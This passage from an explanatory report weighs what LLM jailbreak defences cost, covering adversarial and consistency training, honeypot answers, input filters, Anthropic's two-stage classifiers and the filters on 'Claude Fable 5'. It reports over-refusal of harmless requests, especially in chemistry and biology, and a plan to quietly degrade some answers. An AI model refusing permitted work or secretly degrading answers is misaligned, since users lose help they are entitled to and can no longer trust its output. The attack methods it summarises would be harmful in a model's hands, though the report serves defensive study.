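| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
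| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training lowered the win rate by 14 to 75 percentage points. Mistral's answers beat the older OpenAI model's nine times in ten before the training, but lost more than four times in five after it. Fu and Wang trained different parts of the models than Xhonneux and colleagues did, which may partly explain why the two papers' results differ. The win rate also doesn't distinguish losses due to worse answers from losses due to refusals.

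The regularised variant adds a penalty based on the model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into embeddings and stretches some directions more than others. The penalty evens out the stretching. It comes from a theoretical result about simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input:

$$\text{risk under attack}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^{2}/N^{2})\sum_i\sigma_i^{4}}{\sigma_{\min}^{4}+\epsilon^{4}}\right)+O(1)$$

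The attacker changes $M$ of the $N$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, and the $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches each direction. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ lowers this upper bound, which may explain why perturbing embeddings protects a model against attacks made of real tokens. The result is about error under attack, so it doesn't predict how ordinary answers change.

Fu and Wang conclude that their variant balances robustness and usefulness better. On Vicuna, it kept 28 more points of win rate but gave slightly weaker protection, and on Llama-3.1 it was worse on both. It's also unclear whether the penalty caused any improvement, because they set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for the regularised models and 0.5 for the others, and a smaller $\alpha$ could preserve usefulness by itself. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. Testing a version with $\alpha=0.1$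 and no penalty would show whether the penalty contributes anything.

Continuous training searches for the worst change to each harmful request separately, so it is a defence against input-specific attacks. Most of Fu and Wang's tests also use input-specific attacks. The attack closest to a universal jailbreak is DeepInception, a hand-written scheme that an attacker can reuse for many requests. Its average success rate fell from 39% to 3%, but nobody adapted the scheme to the defended models.

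### Training a model to see through a disguise

Many jailbreaks disguise a request that the model would refuse if someone asked it plainly. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use the model's own reaction to the plain request as the lesson. They make a frozen copy of the model. The model in training receives the disguised request $\tilde x$ and writes an answer, and the copy then works out how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer after the plain request $x$. Training reduces the gap:

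$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the model's answer up to that token, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. Suppose the model begins its answer with "Sure", a word to which it gave a probability of 60% and the copy would give 1% after the plain request. The gap is $\log(0.60/0.01)\approx 4.1$, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. "On-policy" means that the model learns from answers written by its current version. Han and colleagues compare this method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce refusals that the copy wrote before training.

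The attacker in their main test was another language model, which they trained separately against each defended model and then tested on 83 harmful requests it hadn't seen in training. The ability tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; MATH-500, a set of maths problems; and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer.

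| Model and training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% | 16.9% |
| Consistency training | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% | 12.0% |
| Consistency training | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% | 1.2% |
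| gpt-oss-20b, original | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% | 94% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Consistency training | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

Consistency training stopped almost every attack and usually reduced capability less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Still, the paper's title understates the losses by calling them "minimal capability degradation". Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on maths, far more than the margin of error, and all three models scored 8 to 16 points lower on following instructions.

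The comparison also favours consistency training because Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for ordinary fine-tuning. A higher rate changes the weights more at each step, which could account for some of the extra damage. For both methods, they trained on only 100 harmful requests, with no ordinary conversations to protect the model's other abilities.

The attack is close to a universal jailbreak in the looser sense, because a single trained attacker succeeded on at least 94% of new requests against each undefended model. But it wrote a new prompt for each request and revised it after seeing the model's answer. A model that withstands this attacker should also withstand many fixed triggers, though the attacker only wrote persuasive prose and didn't search for strings of odd tokens.

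Han and colleagues also trained models to ignore a user's hint that a wrong answer is correct. Such a hint works much like a universal trigger, since someone can add it to almost any question to make a model less accurate. On Qwen3-8B, hints made the model choose the suggested wrong answer 10.3 percentage points more often before consistency training and 2.5 points more often afterwards. Two other models improved by similar proportions. The training barely changed accuracy on questions without hints, and it restored accuracy that the models had lost on questions with them.

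### Making failures less useful

Another approach is to make a model's answers useless to the attacker when an attack succeeds. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote "honeypot" responses, which look harmful to automatic judges but contain nothing an attacker could act on. They trained models to avoid both honeypots and truly harmful answers, but to produce honeypots rather than harmful answers if an attack succeeds.

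They added this training to two existing defences. The threshold defence makes harmful answers unlikely while keeping the model close to the original on ordinary conversations. Circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Attack success is averaged over the verdicts of four automatic judges.

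| Model and defence | GSM8K | MMLU | Trained attacker | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 75.4% | 64.6% | 84.9% | 90% |
| Threshold | 76.6% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 80% |
| Threshold and honeypots | 76.4% | 64.9% | 59.9% | 87% |
| Circuit breaking | 69.7% | 63.3% | 47.4% | 77% |
| Circuit breaking and honeypots | 72.7% | 64.0% | 54.6% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 87.8% | 73.0% | 77.3% | 86% |
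| Threshold | 87.3% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 56% |
| Threshold and honeypots | 87.5% | 73.0% | 53.0% | 61% |
| Circuit breaking | 84.3% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 77% |
| Circuit breaking and honeypots | 84.4% | 71.8% | 55.1% | 53% |

Simko and colleagues report that adding honeypots to a defence lowers ordinary scores by at most about 1.5 points. Compared with the undefended models, circuit breaking with honeypots lowered school maths scores by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.4 on Qwen. The threshold defence with honeypots barely lowered scores and cut the trained attacker's success rate by about 25 points on both models, though more than half of the attacks still succeeded. A moderate gain in robustness therefore doesn't have to lower scores on these tests.

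These success rates overstate the danger because most of the judges count honeypots as harmful. Under a stricter judge that looked for usable instructions, the trained attacker's success rate against Qwen with circuit breaking fell from 44.4% to 8.3% when the researchers added honeypots. Six outside AI safety researchers also rated the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 4, and their average rating fell from 1.95 to 0.84.

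The attack in the last column of the table is the closest to a universal trigger for chat models. The researchers searched for a two-token prefix using their whole collection of harmful requests, and tried it on 41 requests. The prefix consists of arbitrary embeddings rather than text that someone could type, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. The attack succeeded more than half the time against every defended model, and honeypots made three of the four defences weaker against it.

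On Llama with the threshold defence and honeypots, the shared prefix succeeded 87% of the time and embeddings tailored to each request only 30.6%. With the same options, a tailored attack can never do worse than a shared one, but these attacks placed the embeddings in different positions and searched for different lengths of time. The shared search also optimised for complete harmful answers, while the tailored one optimised only for a compliant opening. The tailored attack's low success rate was therefore partly due to a weak search. A developer can't assume that a defence that stops a tailored attack like this one will also stop a shared trigger.

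### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Reasoning models have more to lose from retraining, because their ability depends on writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Researchers use "safety tax" for the ability a model loses in safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it by comparing reasoning performance $J_r$ after training with performance before it:

$$\Delta_r=J_r(\theta)-J_r(\theta_0)$$

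Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after safety training. If $\Delta_r$ is negative, its size is the tax.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for reasoning models. It fine-tuned three of these models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each answer. The other, from a collection called SafeChain, had long reasoning. The harmful rate below is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

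| Model | GPQA: before | Short refusals | Long refusals | Harmful rate: before | Short refusals | Long refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Retraining s1.1-32B on short refusals lowered its average score across three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, while retraining it on long refusals lowered the score to 56.3%. The model it was built from, which had not yet been trained to reason at length, scored 40.8%, so retraining on short refusals removed the entire gain from reasoning training.

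Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off is avoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, although they conclude that it seems unavoidable. Training on long refusals lowered LIMO's GPQA score by eight points without making it safer, so a gain in safety can't explain that loss. The same data lowered DeepSeek's score by only one point, or two questions, but made it only slightly safer. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text similar to a model's own output does less damage. They compare the retrained models only with the originals. A control trained on equally short reasoning about harmless questions would help show whether the refusals or the short reasoning lowered the scores.

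Other researchers disagree about how large the tax is and what causes it. Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, reported that training on it improved some reasoning scores. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another study found that shorter safety reasoning gives a better balance between safety and reasoning, and a further method avoids damage by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples and reports favourable results on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax and notes that existing remedies still leave a slight loss. That fairly describes the methods it covers, but it doesn't prove that every method must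 cause a loss.

Huang and colleagues asked their harmful questions plainly, with no trigger or jailbreak, so they measured the capability lost by teaching refusal but not any further loss from making the model robust. A model that refuses plain requests isn't necessarily robust. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model. Both answered safely every time a harmful request appeared directly in a long text. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, 18% of one version's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

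### Lost ability or needless refusal?

A model can score lower on a test because it has forgotten something, reasons less well or has stopped answering. After ordinary fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Even if all its answers were guesses, that score would mean it gave usable answers to only about 14% of the questions. It may therefore have kept most of its knowledge but refused to answer or given garbled answers. Han and colleagues did find that this version refused many harmless requests.

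The models that Huang and colleagues trained on short refusals still scored well above chance on GPQA, so they were answering many of the questions. Their losses look more like damage to reasoning than refusals, perhaps because the models had learned to stop thinking early. That would also explain why s1.1-32B's scores fell most on problems that need many steps, such as a set of 30 competition maths problems, where it went from 12 correct answers to four.

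Refusals can also rise far more than knowledge scores fall, as Mai and colleagues found with a retrained version of Llama 3. Simko and colleagues' ability tests wouldn't reveal such a change, because they contain only ordinary questions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B began to refuse many more harmless prompts even though it was trained on refusals it had written itself.

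The studies use different models, attacks and tests, so their losses can't be compared directly. The closest comparison is on Qwen3-8B, which two of the teams defended against trained attackers. Consistency training stopped about 99% of attacks but lowered science and maths scores by around 20 points. The threshold defence with honeypots lowered the school maths score by less than half a point, but about half of the attacks succeeded. The attackers differed, and the one facing the honeypot models could also write the first few words of the model's answer. These results fit a trade-off between robustness and capability. However, consistency training on gpt-oss-20b stopped every attack and lowered scores by only five points on science and two on maths, so the large loss on Qwen3-8B may have more to do with how that model was trained than with robustness itself.

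## What does altering or screening the input cost?

Without changing a model's weights, a developer can defend it by altering the text it receives or by having a second model screen the conversation. Altering the text has lowered text classifiers' clean accuracy by about 2.5 to 10 points, and by more in cruder versions, because the defence discards words that the classifier needed. Screening does much less harm on average. A system that Anthropic described in January 2026 refuses about one request in 2,000 and adds about 1% to the computation. But false positives are much more common in some subjects than in others, and even when the rate is low, the chance of at least one grows over a long task.

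### Deleting words that don't fit

The early triggers were strings of odd words, so defenders could look for words that didn't belong. A language model can measure this with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the language model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50.

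*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests a defense that checks each word in a text and deletes it if its removal lowers the perplexity. The classifiers in the test label a text by filling in a blank, such as the missing word in "It was ___" next to a film review. Each was trained on only 16 examples per class. The attacker searched for triggers on the underlying language model, without seeing the finished classifiers, and succeeded if any one of several triggers changed a correct answer.

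| | Hate speech | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of clean accuracy from the filter | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Success of five-token adversarial triggers, before and after | 51.1%, 17.9% | 62.6%, 14.4% |
| Success of backdoor triggers, before and after | 99.6%, 87.9% | 99.9%, 79.7% |

The filter stopped most of the adversarial triggers but few of the backdoors. Accuracy probably fell because the filter deletes improbable words, which often carry the meaning. For example, deleting "lugubrious" from "a lugubrious comedy" makes the phrase more predictable but removes the reviewer's opinion.

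These results are close to a best case for the filter because the researchers searched for their triggers with no filter in place. An adaptive attacker could search for triggers with low perplexity.

Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores each word by how much removing it lowers perplexity, and flags the whole input as suspicious if the highest score exceeds a threshold chosen using clean inputs. A filter like this leaves unflagged inputs unchanged, so its side effect is wrongly flagging some clean inputs rather than damaging their text.

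### Hiding words at random and voting

Random masking doesn't require the defender to know which words are suspicious. The system makes many copies of the input and hides a random selection of words in each. The classifier labels every copy, and the system returns the most common label. If the trigger is hidden in most of the copies, that label should be correct.

The vote can also provide a guarantee. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ words in a text of $n$ words, and each copy leaves $s$ words visible. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is:

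$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

The attacker can influence only these copies, so any label's share of the vote can change by at most $\Delta$. With two classes, the answer is safe if the winning label has more than $50\% + \Delta$ of the vote. In a 20-word review with six words visible, $\Delta$ is 30% for one changed word and 52% for two. The answer is therefore safe from any change to one word if the winning label has more than 80% of the vote, but even a unanimous vote can't guarantee it against changes to two.

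Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, explain why universal triggers call for particularly heavy masking. An input-specific attack relies on a delicate combination of changed and original words, so hiding almost any of them can break it. A universal trigger works in almost any text, so the defender has to hide the trigger itself. If a single visible trigger word is enough for the attack to succeed, a trigger of $r$ words has to be completely hidden in more than half of the copies. The share $p$ of words hidden must then satisfy:

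$$p^{\,r}>0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>0.5^{1/r}$$

The minimum share of words to mask is 50% for a one-word trigger, 71% for two words and 87% for five. Masking 87% of a 20-word review leaves the model only two or three words to judge it by. In Lou and colleagues' tests, raising the masked share from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered the success of universal attacks by only about 6%, from roughly 96%, while accuracy fell by about 35%. Masking has more trouble stopping universal attacks than input-specific ones, whereas in adversarial training on images, resisting a shared perturbation reduced accuracy less than resisting a separate one for each input.

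Lou and colleagues' remedy keeps the heavy masking but makes the classifier better at labeling texts from the words that remain. They search for extra words to add to the classifier's prompt, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. A prompt scores well if the classifier labels masked texts correctly and its predictions match those it makes on the full text with an ordinary prompt. They then combine the predictions from the five best prompts by vote. The table shows results on film reviews with 70% of words masked. The universal attack is the one Wallace and colleagues introduced, and the input-specific attack misspells a few words.

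| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success of universal attack | Accuracy under universal attack | Success of input-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 96.9% | 53.0% | 93.0% |
| Plain masking | 80.8% | 79.9% | 60.2% | 45.2% |
| CR-UTP | 85.5% | 50.6% | 75.9% | 21.3% |

CR-UTP lowered clean accuracy by 7 points, and half of the universal attacks still succeeded. It is unclear how much this improves on plain masking, because another table in the paper lists plain masking's clean accuracy as 70.5%, about ten points lower than in this one.

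Results also varied between datasets. On Yelp reviews of businesses, which are longer, CR-UTP cut the success of another universal attack from 87.9% to 20.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points. On news articles, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points and raised accuracy under attack only from 78.6% to 78.7%. Voting is also slow, taking about eight seconds to certify the answer for one sentence.

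*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to damage the text less than earlier methods do. It first trims the input to its most informative words. It then makes copies in which some words are replaced with synonyms instead of blanks, and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group. The copies still read as sentences, which should help accuracy. But the guarantee still covers only a limited number of changed words, and a long trigger could exceed that limit.

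### Altering a chat model's prompts

These methods suit classifiers, which often need only the gist of a text. A chat model has to follow exact instructions, and one missing word can change a request or break a program.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 11 defences on six open models. A perplexity filter had little effect on accuracy in a hard test of general knowledge, but it blocked many of the harmless requests among 1,000 real user queries. Mai and colleagues' perplexity filter had caused no extra refusals. The difference may come from the thresholds, or from the queries, since real users write in many languages, paste in code and make spelling mistakes.

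Defences that rewrote the prompt had other drawbacks. Retokenisation, which splits words into unusual pieces, reduced accuracy substantially. SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt, used the most computation. Models that paraphrased the prompt before answering refused few harmless requests, but most of them became less safe. Llama 3.1 accepted 7.5% of plainly harmful requests without paraphrasing and 31.5% with it. None of these requests contained a trigger, so the figures measure a side effect of paraphrasing, not how well it stops attacks.

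A language model that judges each prompt without being trained for the job can be far too strict. In the same study, a defence called Self-Defend cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted from 15% to 0.5%, but Gemma 2 with the same defence refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts with sensitive wording. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a filter built on GPT-4 against phrases that lower the confidence a model expresses in its answers. The filter removed up to 19% of the examples that contained no such phrase but caught few of the cases where a phrase had worked.

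*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) varied the settings of several simple filters for suspicious suffixes and found that stricter settings stopped more attacks but damaged more harmless inputs.

### Training a separate classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use models trained to recognise dangerous conversations, and leave the prompt unchanged. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of conversations, some allowed and some not, and the developers translate, reword and disguise them to add variety. They then train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model writes it. If the second classifier's score passes a threshold,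 the system stops the answer.

Adding training data based on the rules about harmless content also improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more innocent users.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this system, and their results are easy to confuse. The first, a prototype, underwent red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

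The improved version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal figure is imprecise because it represents a difference of 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one succeeded in the first five days. Over the next two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak.

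### A cheap first stage and a stronger second stage

Cunningham and colleagues described the successor in January 2026. The first of several changes was to replace the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the request. This made the system harder to break but increased the compute used by the classifiers by half.

They then cut the cost by adding an inexpensive first stage, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the stronger classifier. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is:

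$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

In one version, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the stronger classifier in the second stage, and it passed about 10% of traffic to that second stage. Average compute was therefore about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times that of running the stronger classifier on everything.

The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produced while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so average computation falls to about 0.055 times what the next stage would need to check all traffic. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier version's computation, in line with the reported saving.

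The two stages also keep refusals low. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag alone doesn't trigger a refusal. The stronger classifier also scores each flagged exchange, and the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores. The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so about 99% of flagged exchanges still go through. The average works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

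The whole system uses 3.5% as much computation as the researchers' version of the older classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it increases the guarded model's computation by about 1%, though the 3.5% figure is sometimes misread as that increase.

### Robustness, refusals and cost together

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards for breaking each of four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

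| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (older design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, small model first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

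The two-stage system with a small model had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the older design, about half the refusals and little more than a quarter of the cost. A better method can therefore improve robustness while reducing both false positives and cost. Within a single system, however, lowering the threshold still catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

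It's less clear that the final system is more robust than the one before it. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, they would find one or none about 48% of the time even if the final system were as vulnerable as the version with a small model, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the older design. The three newer systems together give better evidence of progress, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with the older design's 13 in 695,000. These comparisons are less reliable because the tests also changed between systems. The researchers replaced half of the forbidden questions before testing the two-stage systems and raised the largest reward to $35,000, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

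Participants found four attacks that obtained answers to all eight questions under the older design, and one under the single classifier. They found none for the two-stage system with a small model, but experts outside the reward programme later used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for it. The final system was tested for about 1,736 hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it when Anthropic published the results. The experts' success against its predecessor is a reason to treat that result with caution.

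Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, the drop is only about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, so its main advantage is that it needs less compute. These rates also include any real attacks that the system correctly refused, so they are upper limits on the rate of false positives.

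Strong classifiers can also make a model less capable for attackers, because getting past them often requires elaborate disguises that make the model worse at answering the question. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The large difference suggests that an attacker might find another disguise that lowers accuracy less.

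### Who gets the false positives

The rate at which classifiers block harmless requests varies widely between subjects, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. The improved 2025 classifiers, which looked only for chemical weapons, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of the harder ones in GPQA. In a sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from real users, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Those additional 3.4 points are about nine times the average increase of 0.38 points over all traffic.

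Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers did poorly on hard questions because they had too little knowledge of chemistry. Larger classifiers had fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation. Better classifiers could therefore help chemists without making the system easier to attack.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate rate for chemistry in the newer system, but they mention that the probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The second stage presumably clears many of these, but the 0.05% average may not apply to chemistry. The rates also depend on how wide a safety margin the developer chooses, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 later in 2026 were stricter.

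### How small rates add up

A long task gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. If each exchange has the same probability $q$ of a false positive, and each flag is independent of the others, the probability of at least one in $n$ exchanges is:

$$P=1-(1-q)^{n}$$

| Rate per exchange | 10 exchanges | 50 exchanges | 200 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.38% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 53% |
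| 3.4% | 29% | 82% | 99.9% |

At 0.05%, about one in ten tasks of 200 exchanges would be interrupted, and at 0.38% more than half would. The estimate in the 0.38% row is probably too high, because Sharma and colleagues measured refusals per conversation, and a conversation can contain several exchanges.

It is also unrealistic to assume that flags are independent. Whether a filter flags an exchange depends mostly on its content, and exchanges within a task tend to be about the same thing. A chemist's requests, for example, may come close to the threshold far more often than a novelist's. The classifiers also read earlier parts of the conversation, so content that caused one flag can cause another.

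If false positives cluster in certain kinds of task, interruptions become rarer for most users and almost unavoidable for a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of tasks involve sensitive chemistry and have a false-positive rate of 4% per exchange, while the other 99% have a rate of 0.01%. The average is still about 0.05%. Over 200 exchanges, nearly all the chemistry tasks are interrupted at least once, compared with 2% of the others. That is about 3% of all tasks, compared with 9.5% if every task had the average rate.

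*The Price of Safety* (2026) tested AI agents that store information from earlier turns and use it later. One screen for suspicious content blocked a single turn in each of three long conversations. It blocked the same turns every time the researchers repeated the experiment, so starting again would not have helped those users.

The blocked turn also affected the agent's later answers, because it changed what the agent stored in memory. In one of the conversations, only 31% of those answers matched the undefended agent's word for word, compared with all of them when the screen never blocked anything. The altered answers weren't worse on average. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points, though the paper attributes this to chance differences in what the agents stored. An interruption therefore doesn't always ruin a task, and the harm depends on whether the system stops, retries or hands the request to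 a weaker model.

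## What did strict filters cost users of Claude Fable 5?

The filters Anthropic placed around Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 kept users from much of its ability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, though they didn't make the model itself less capable. By Anthropic's count, the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Independent testers found that the filters blocked nearly every question on some subjects and hardly any on others. How much a user lost also depended on whether a weaker model answered the blocked questions.

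### A filter around an unchanged model

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity filters lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. To Fable 5, the public version, it added classifiers that screen for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the system notified the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

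The biology filter diverted most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. The day after the launch, even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic described Fable 5's performance in sessions with no fallback as "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's. The ability was still in the weights, and Anthropic controlled who could use it. The 5% fallback rate is an average over all subjects, though, and the rate was probably far higher for biologists.

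Anthropic had planned to give subtly worse answers to requests for help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and a day later the company switched to a visible fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which had criticised the plan, welcomed the change but said that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Hidden degradation would also have made the model harder to test, because testers can't easily tell secretly degraded answers from those of a less capable model. They can count visible fallbacks and score them separately.

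In return, the filters made Fable 5 hard to misuse. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking them, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

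### Why Anthropic blocked harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's filters block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

A simple calculation, which is not Anthropic's, shows when such a margin makes sense. Suppose a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Answering a harmful request does damage $H$, and blocking a harmless one does damage $B$. Blocking is the better choice when:

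$$pH>(1-p)B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Almost every request blocked near that threshold will be harmless. A fallback does less damage than a refusal, so it lowers $B$ and justifies a wider margin.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who misleads a classifier slightly may get a request past the threshold, but with a wide margin, the requests that the classifier only just blocks are mostly harmless. The attacker has to mislead the classifier much more to get dangerous help.

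Anthropic's published list of the cybersecurity work it means to block includes malware, but also penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, because the same work is dangerous without that permission. The filters also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They are supposed to allow debugging, log analysis and secure coding, but Anthropic accepts that they will block some of this work too, as part of the safety margin.

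### What the June scores measured

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June article in the newsletter The Batch, described how the filters complicated independent testing. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests automatically. Through the API, which connects developers' software to the model, developers received a refusal for a flagged request unless they had turned on this fallback. Testers could therefore let Opus 4.8 answer, which mixed two models' scores, or count each refusal as a failure.

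The company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways, and later did the same with the model's September successor, Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the refusals mainly to questions about biology and cybersecurity. The Vals Index in the table combines several of the company's tests. Terminal-Bench measures work on the command line, and SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

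| Test and model | Flagged tasks go to an Opus model | Flagged tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
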